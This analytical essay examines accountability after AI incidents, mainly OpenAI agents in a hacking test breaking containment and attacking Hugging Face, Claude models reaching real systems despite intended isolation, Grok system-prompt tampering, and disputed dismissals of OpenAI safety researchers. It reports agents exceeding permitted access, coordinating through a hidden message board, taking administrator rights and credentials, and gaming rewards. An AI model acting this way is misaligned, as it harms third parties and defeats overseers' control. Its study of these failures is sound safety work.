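OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post of 26 August, and the technical report that OpenAI released with it give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. |
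| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out a software store in the research systems. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. |
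| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to start stopping the test. |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. |
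| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. |

The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI knew of it for about a week. OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July.

The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board. When the store failed a week later, OpenAI says, neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders handling the outage. Staff had noticed the most important fact in both May and June, but the leaders did not have it when they had to decide what the outage meant. They treated the outage as a security flaw to patch. Rebuilding the store happened to wipe the message board, and the agents had made another by 8 July.

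OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure. Bloomberg's Metz and Stone and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both quoted the weaker one. OpenAI qualified both statements with "the benefit of hindsight", which is fair for late May, when a team had seen one agent behaving oddly. By 5 July, responders did not need hindsight to see that the problem was serious, because they had found that agents had taken over part of the company's research systems.

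### Active failures and latent conditions

In Reason's terms, active failures are things people do, so the models' actions do not qualify. A model under test is closer to the hazard that the defences are supposed to contain. The candidates for active failures are the decision to let the test run on 27 June, the decision to resume testing on 7 July, and possibly the handling of the May observation, although OpenAI has not said whether the team that made it told anyone else.

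The on-call staff would probably pass the substitution test. In ExploitGym, models have to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so an alert about hacking during a run could easily look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI has since changed the rule the staff worked under, so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so if it had been classed among the most severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the activity.

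The restart is harder to defend. It came one day after responders had finished closing the routes they knew about, and whoever approved it was in effect vouching that the test environment would now contain the agents. The agents had just shown that they could find routes nobody knew about, and they were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI does not say in its description of the restart who approved it or on what evidence.

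These decisions were more dangerous because OpenAI did not use its automated monitors on the tests. The monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI was already using them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

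The test itself also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had rewarded some similar rule-breaking, so the agents had learned to persist in ways nobody intended. Escalation was also weak. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure of these points in June and July.

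OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", much like Reason's picture of holes lining up. This explanation fits the final attack reasonably well, but it fits the earlier stages less well because staff had seen agents getting round their restrictions in May, June and July.

### Why nobody was named

OpenAI refers to people by role, as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and does not say that any of them did wrong. The outside investigation could not establish who was responsible either. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period began on the day testing resumed, after most of the important human decisions had been made. Their 91-page analysis concentrates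 on how the agents worked together.

OpenAI examined those decisions with help from advisers it brought in, including the security company CrowdStrike. Its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, a spokesperson said in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents when it published the technical report.

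The on-call staff should probably remain anonymous. Naming them would blame two or three people for a badly designed procedure, and might discourage others from reporting something odd. The case for anonymity is weaker for whoever left the hacking tests unmonitored or approved the restart. Haddon-Cave named senior officers in the Nimrod case. OpenAI's accounts, however, leave both senior and junior staff unnamed, and the only leaders they mention in connection with the warnings are those who did not understand them.

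OpenAI also had legal reasons to be discreet. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena earlier that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company expecting lawsuits might leave out names whether or not it had a just culture, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has one. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell what limits the staff had set.

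### Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access

On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The contractor Irregular had provided the test environments. The instructions for each test said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

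The statement was addressed to a model, but Anthropic's staff also relied on it. They ran Claude without its usual safeguards, which Anthropic says is safe only if the test is properly contained.

Anthropic attributed the error to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and said neither company had known about the open connection. It did not say what each had understood. Perhaps each thought the other was responsible for closing the connection, or they had never agreed whether it should be closed. Either way, the belief that it was closed was sincere but poorly grounded. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing would have helped expose the problem. The organisations behind the Nimrod safety case had relied on one another in a similar way.

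The error went unnoticed for about six months. In July Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. The runs involved in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for somebody to step in, but Anthropic mostly checked a sample of test records afterwards. The two affected organisations that it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

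Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* argues that the number of known incidents depends partly on whether anyone has looked for them. Anthropic's review took a day, but nobody carried it out until another company's failure made it necessary. The fourth incident supports this argument but also shows that a day was not enough. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

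Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems it attacked were part of the exercise. After further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and pursued the task recklessly.

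This correction makes Anthropic answerable for more of what happened, because it shared responsibility for the test arrangements with Irregular but trained the models alone. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to shift blame to a contractor, it would have left the July version uncorrected. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the machines had been offline as intended.

In the July post, Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" let Anthropic accept the job of fixing the problem without admitting sole fault. This is close to Dekker's forward-looking accountability, in which people are responsible for putting things right.

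A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more specific, admitting that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this missed tests run by outsiders. The post also claims that Anthropic's "internal security posture" did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened in somebody else's environment. That is true only in the narrow sense that no model broke out of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic had still decided how closely to check the contractor's systems.

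Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. This wording avoids telling the model something false if somebody leaves a connection open, but the people running the test still need to check whether the machine is offline.

### How the laboratories described Irregular's part

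Meta and OpenAI also had incidents in tests by Irregular, OpenAI's being separate from the Hugging Face attack. The companies described the same fault differently. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding", which implies two parties. OpenAI blamed a "testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, which attributes the error to the contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta also pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. That description does not assign responsibility for the fault.

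Irregular's website lists Google as a customer. In early August Irregular would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The company said there were "no current open issues" and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Its silence hurts customers, because when one check turns out to be bad, everyone who relied on the same checker should look again, and they can do this faster if the checker tells them what went wrong.

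The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls the Anthropic incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures by models. This is a persuasive account of how the models got online, but it does not follow that Irregular bears most of the responsibility, because each laboratory chose to hand over a model with reduced safeguards and could have asked for proof that the machines were offline.

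How much each company would have to pay may depend on contracts that outsiders have not seen. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises businesses that buy AI models to ask which outsiders test them and how the contracts divide responsibility, liability and indemnity. None of the four companies answered when The Record asked whether the organisations their models had broken into were considering legal action. If a rule as strict as the one for American nuclear licensees applied to AI tests, a laboratory would be responsible for the accuracy of the statement "no internet access", no matter who had set up the machine, and could recover its losses from the contractor afterwards.

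### Robinson's argument about missing expertise

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw those for 12 major launches, resigned in the same week that OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* gives the essay's title as "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

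Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He thinks human error is inevitable, so a laboratory needs several layers of protection and slow, careful planning to stop one error from becoming a disaster. He believes this need is new because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months before. He also wants new science before companies build much more capable models, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model will make safe choices when people are not watching.

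Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He thought safety practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. This is a significant concession from someone at the company, though it implies that those practices were adequate for earlier models.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use, because it had given people licence to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a "massive success". He argued that if models were now too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this through iterative deployment. That argument is strongest for problems that only appear in use, but Brundage was complaining about the release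 of models with flaws the company already knew about.

Mowshowitz supported Robinson but thought the need was not new. He also doubted that the practices of a well-run nuclear plant would be enough for much more capable systems.

Robinson's evidence about recruitment is limited to the people he met, and the Hugging Face timeline supports his argument better. An engineer from an industry with strict shutdown rules would probably have asked on 27 June who had the authority to stop the test, and on 7 July what had changed to make a restart safe. But the Davis-Besse failures happened at a nuclear plant, and many of the people who approved the Nimrod safety case had spent their careers in aviation. Experienced staff may know which questions to ask but not ask them when a deadline is close.

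### Whether the laboratories are drifting as NASA did

In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories are prone to the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA. They traced four mechanisms from earlier research in three well-documented failures: the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. The mechanisms were pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps safety information from the people who need it, and the weakening of independent oversight. They then looked for signs of these mechanisms in AI development, such as researchers' public resignations and safety policies that companies write and enforce for themselves.

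The paper's boldest claim is that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a disaster. Challenger supports this, because Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the rules. The other two cases fit less well. The paper itself describes operators at Three Mile Island relying on informal workarounds that had drifted far from the written procedures, and Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA, which is not compliance in any ordinary sense. Challenger alone is enough to show that compliance does not guarantee safety, but not how often compliant organisations fail.

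The choice of cases is another problem, because all three ended in an accident, and many organisations work under production pressure for decades without one. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they lead to disaster. They also admit that "consistency is not proof", since researchers' resignations and revised policies could equally come from organisations that are learning. The comparison is also limited, they say, because engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, while the warning signs in an AI model are vaguer, and because AI companies talk about their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did.

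Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence of what models can now do. The human decisions behind it are a better test of their argument. Observations from May and June did not reach the leaders who needed them in July, a clear example of organisational structure blocking information. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop, much as the engineers at Morton Thiokol had to show that a launch was unsafe. The company under investigation chose the period that METR and Redwood examined, which is a weak form of independent oversight.

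Normalisation is harder to find at OpenAI. The shuttle engineers had knowingly accepted the same kind of damage flight after flight. At OpenAI, different people saw different parts of the problem over about six weeks, and the outage led to a real attempt at repair. That looks more like poor communication than a slowly changing standard. OpenAI also says it is strengthening its existing incident response plan "and how we put it into practice", but this does not establish whether the staff on duty had fully complied with the plan.

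The paper proposes a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning would be expected to change its safety policies when new safety information arrives, and one that is drifting to loosen them when competitors make progress. OpenAI tightened its rules after July, but almost any company would do so after a public failure, so changes made before one are more informative. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards instead of doing its tasks. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use as faulty. These decisions look like learning, but Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in use. A study of published policies would miss these errors because reviewers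 made them when judging individual warnings.

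## xAI and OpenAI: employees blamed or dismissed

OpenAI and Anthropic singled out no employee when they explained their test failures. In February 2025, by contrast, a founder of Elon Musk's company xAI had blamed a change to its chatbot, Grok, on a new employee who, the founder said, had not yet absorbed the company's culture. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and suspect that OpenAI punished them for their work on safety. Neither xAI nor OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to judge what the employees did.

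### Who could change Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions on the social network X, which Musk also owns. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

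Babuschkin was defending xAI against the charge that it had deliberately censored Grok. But if his account is right, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. That was a latent condition unrelated to the person's previous employer.

On 14 May Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change broke company policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

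By May, xAI had a review process, but an employee could deploy a new prompt without going through it. xAI conceded this in the second of its promised fixes.

xAI did not discuss in public how the people who made these changes would do on the substitution test. In February the employee might well pass. If engineers routinely edited the prompt alone, a well-meaning one had no particular reason to stop and ask, though some peers would probably say that an instruction to hide criticism of the owner needed a second opinion. The May case depends on facts that xAI left out, such as who had access and how the person got round the review. If staff often bypassed it for urgent repairs, the breach looks like a local habit. If someone defeated a working control to insert a political message, it was at least reckless. "Unauthorized" covers both.

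Grok failed again in July, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to Grok on X. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok liable to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to a few lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. xAI then removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

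This time xAI did not describe the change as unauthorised or blame an employee. Requiring a reviewer for every change might not have prevented the failure, because a reviewer could easily have read those lines and thought them harmless. To catch the problem, someone would have had to test Grok on hostile posts before the update went live. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders spot questionable instructions, but only after Grok was already following them. The three failures had different immediate causes, but in each, a change reached the public without a test that would have exposed its effects, and dismissing the person responsible in February or May would not have changed that.

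### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Monitors like OpenAI's can only read what a model writes out, and some newer designs could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

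Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected that the three had passed details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted app. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

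The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and none in writing:

| Researcher | Reason that the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR, or with a third party, through "unsanctioned channels". | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. |
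| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being the source for The Information and point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt told the Journal that he had not leaked confidential information to the site either.

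OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes".

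That promise is close to a just culture policy, and on Wang's account it should have protected her. Opening the wrong email in a combined inbox is a slip, and the access that IT had left open was a latent condition. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what the problem was. OpenAI may have information that would change this assessment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", which it has not described.

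Korbak's use of Signal is harder to classify. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution across Silicon Valley. If his colleagues used them too, the substitution test would favour him. But the lost messages were the evidence most likely to clear him, and without them he cannot show that he said only what he was allowed to say, nor can OpenAI use them to prove a leak.

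### Whether it was retaliation

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, 2026). He had also argued internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

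The lack of written reasons gives some support to this view, since an employer with a clear case can usually state it. The three dismissals on one afternoon also had three different explanations, which could mean that the company decided whom to dismiss before it had found reasons, although an investigation into one leak can also turn up unrelated breaches.

OpenAI had a real secret to protect, which counts against the view that it set out to silence a critic. Even Anthropic, when it gave METR "employee-like access" that autumn, told staff not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Publicly voicing concern about the pace of AI development is also unlikely to have been enough to get someone dismissed, since by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on the subject. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation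 mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation is also plausible, and would mean that the company neither caught a leaker nor set out to silence a critic.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, in April 2024, when it removed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The precedent suggests either that OpenAI enforces its rules consistently or that it tends to suspect its safety staff. To tell which, one would need to know how it treated people in other departments who had similar contact with outsiders.

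Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked in a letter of 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If so, the company ignored an accurate warning, which makes the fear of retaliation more understandable but does not prove that OpenAI retaliated. No court, regulator or outside investigator has published a finding that settles why OpenAI dismissed the three.

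### What a fair process would require

Most private employers in California can dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that public employees with a right to keep their jobs must receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give their side before dismissal. In Britain, under the code of practice from the conciliation service Acas, employers should put the allegation in writing, hold a meeting and allow an appeal. Where practicable, different people should carry out the investigation and the disciplinary hearing.

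A written allegation would have been particularly useful here because accounts of what went wrong differ. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the Journal wrote about model designs, while Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason not to publish a written allegation, but not a good reason to withhold one from the person accused.

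The three had some opportunity to answer. Investigators questioned them about a week before the dismissals, and Balesni says they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. But Korbak and colleagues write that coworkers were also circulating an allegation, never put to them, about a board-level memo. An employee can answer a question about Signal without knowing that the employer really suspects something else. A proper hearing would have given Korbak, for example, the dates and contents of the messages at issue, and let him call as witnesses the people at OpenAI and METR who knew what he had permission to discuss.

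It is not publicly known who decided to dismiss them. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Anyone who had argued with the researchers about METR's access, or who was responsible for keeping the secret that leaked, had a stake in the outcome. OpenAI could have asked an outside lawyer to establish the facts, or at least to hear an appeal. It had brought in a law firm after its directors removed Sam Altman. A lawyer paid by OpenAI would not have been wholly independent, but would have had less reason to protect an earlier decision.

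None of this would have stopped OpenAI from acting quickly. It could have cut off the researchers' access on the day it began to suspect a leak, and dismissed them only after hearing their answers.

### Legal protection for people who warn

SB 53, the California law that penalises developers for false safety statements, also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other requirements. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person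 who used it informed.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that existing law does not and probably should not protect Californians who disclose information to private third parties or the press. He reserved judgement on the dismissals themselves. If he is right about the law, it does not protect the researchers' messages to Greenblatt as whistleblowing, even if they concerned a real danger.

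But Korbak's complaint is mainly about what he said inside OpenAI, which SB 53 can protect. He would first have to show that his warnings qualified. "This design will be harder to monitor" is a serious concern, but a court might not regard it as a specific and substantial danger. If he could also show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, and harder to meet without a written record.

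People further from safety work, such as a product engineer who happens to find a hidden test failure, may not be "covered employees" under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager. But much dangerous conduct in AI development may be legal, so reports of it may not be protected.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.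 The bill would protect disclosures to officials, Congress and people inside the company, but not to independent evaluators or journalists.

There is good reason for that limit, because an employee who could choose any outside recipient might pick one who was careless with secrets or worked for a competitor, and no employer could then keep a design confidential. But government channels only help if officials can understand and pursue what they hear. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, an informed employee could be the state's best source, and protecting such employees matters more than their small number suggests.

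Evaluators invited in by the company are a more promising exception, because they have already agreed to confidentiality. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut such people out, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers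 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The researchers had asked for clear rules on outside contacts. These rules are fairly clear, so staff no longer have to guess whether a private message to an assessor is acceptable. But someone with bad news about a manager's decision would have to let the company know before discussing it properly, which is likely to deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from.

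### Removing the deviant part

Five years before these dismissals, Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham University Business School, criticised an approach to AI safety governance that finds and removes whatever has deviated (*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, 2021). He named it after the film *Blade Runner*, in which police officers hunt down rogue androids. This approach focuses on a deviant individual or subsystem, seeks retribution for past behaviour, measures people against a fixed standard and works in secret. Macrae already saw it in the blaming of human operators for the failures of complex AI, such as the safety driver charged after a self-driving Uber killed a woman in 2018.

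He prefers the model of the air crash investigator, or "tin kicker", who examines the whole system and asks why the behaviour made sense to people at the time, without assigning blame. Everyone involved contributes to the inquiry, but the investigators control its findings.

Babuschkin's explanation in February fits Macrae's description well. xAI's repair in July, when it found and deleted the faulty lines, also fits, though less obviously. xAI had to delete the lines, but an air accident investigator would also have asked who approved them and what tests they had passed. OpenAI's inquiry was closed, but the comparison is less fair to OpenAI in another respect, because it was looking for the source of a leak and so had to look for a person. Even so, an inquiry in Macrae's style would also have examined why Wang still had access to the inbox and why staff did not know which channels they could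 use with METR.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) argues that OpenAI has policed its safety staff strictly, but not its own behaviour. Its authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but OpenAI did dismiss three people over a suspected leak, yet it blamed no individual for letting the tests continue before the Hugging Face attack.

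A company could defend treating mistakes and leaks somewhat differently. The staff who let the test run in June were probably trying to do their jobs under a poor procedure, whereas someone who knowingly gives away a secret cannot call it a mistake. Some breaches warrant removal. If the person who altered Grok in May deliberately defeated a control to spread a political message, xAI could hardly let them keep access to the prompt, however weak the control was. Air crash investigators can leave blame aside partly because employers, licensing bodies and the police deal with it. Learning without sanctions does not always work either. By Macrae's own account, Tesla did not acknowledge federal investigators' recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016, and Uber gave itself up to five years to build a safety management system for its test cars.

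## What the cases share, and how to respond to an inaccurate sign-off

The table compares the cases so far, in which the penalties were only loosely related to how much the signer knew.

| Case | What the signer knew | What made the false statement likely | Consequences | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt: a bag labelled "Versed" | The nurse believed the label but had not read the drug's name | The cabinet listed drugs by generic name and released vecuronium on override | A jury convicted the nurse and she lost her licence; the hospital had to correct its failings | The cabinets stopped releasing the drug on override |
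| Nimrod safety case | Approvers thought the aircraft safe, though some had not read the work; the inquiry found that BAE managers hid unfinished analysis | Cuts, weak supervision and faith in a 30-year record | The inquiry named ten people; apparently no prosecutions | A separate regulator and duty holders |
| Davis-Besse letters | Disputed: a jury convicted Geisen, a licensing board cleared him | Pressure to avoid an early shutdown; a reactor head that was hard to inspect | Juries convicted two employees; the company paid $28 million | The regulator considered a wider rule for individuals, then dropped it |
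| 737 MAX training | Forkner believed his statement at first; what he understood later is disputed | Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training | A jury acquitted Forkner; Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion | Boeing promised an anti-fraud programme that prosecutors later found inadequate |
| Sellafield fuel records | Workers knew the figures came from other fuel | A tedious duplicate check and a spreadsheet that was easy to copy | BNFL dismissed at least three workers; the chief executive and seven board members left | New leadership, retraining and more safety staff |
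| Daihatsu tests | Some staff must have known that results were false | Demands for good results and no way to report bad ones | Daihatsu halted shipments of every model | Outsiders searched past tests and the company published what they found |
| Altman's alleged statement about a safety review | Disputed: Murati testified that it was untrue; what he believed is unknown | Word of mouth served as clearance | None known; a law firm found that his conduct did not require his removal | OpenAI must now have a committee review each model |
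| "No internet access" in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and Irregular believed it without checking | A misunderstanding between the two companies | Anthropic named no employee | Anthropic asks partners to verify isolation before every test |
| OpenAI's restart of hacking tests | Unknown: OpenAI has not said who approved it or on what evidence | Warnings that did not reach leaders | OpenAI named no employee | Responders must pause activity unless they can quickly rule out a severe alert |

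The people who most clearly knew they were making a false statement did not receive the heaviest personal penalties. Vaught made a sincere mistake, reported it and was convicted of two felonies, while the Sellafield workers lost their jobs. In Vaught's case a patient had died, and prosecutors could link the death to what one person did on one afternoon. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. These also became public through an accident, a leak or a lawsuit, whereas organisations that find a bad sign-off early and deal with it sensibly rarely make the news.

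In most of the cases, somebody in the organisation already knew the fact that would have corrected the statement. Goyal had seen how little of the reactor head was visible, ground crew knew how often Nimrods leaked, and OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is typical. They say that people knew of the hazards before disasters but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting, and they reject the idea that disasters are usually freak accidents. The "no internet access" statement is an exception, since apparently neither company knew the connection was open. A better way to report problems would not have helped there, because somebody would first have had to check the connection.

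### Officers who certify the impossible

Some people sign false statements because the organisation has made a true one unacceptable. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), by two retired officers working at the US Army War College, describes how this happened in the US Army. It starts from a 2002 study at the college, which found that company commanders had to provide 297 days of training a year but had only 256 days available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where units were going through the deployment cycle and found none where companies could complete every mandatory task. Yet units could rarely report that they had not finished.

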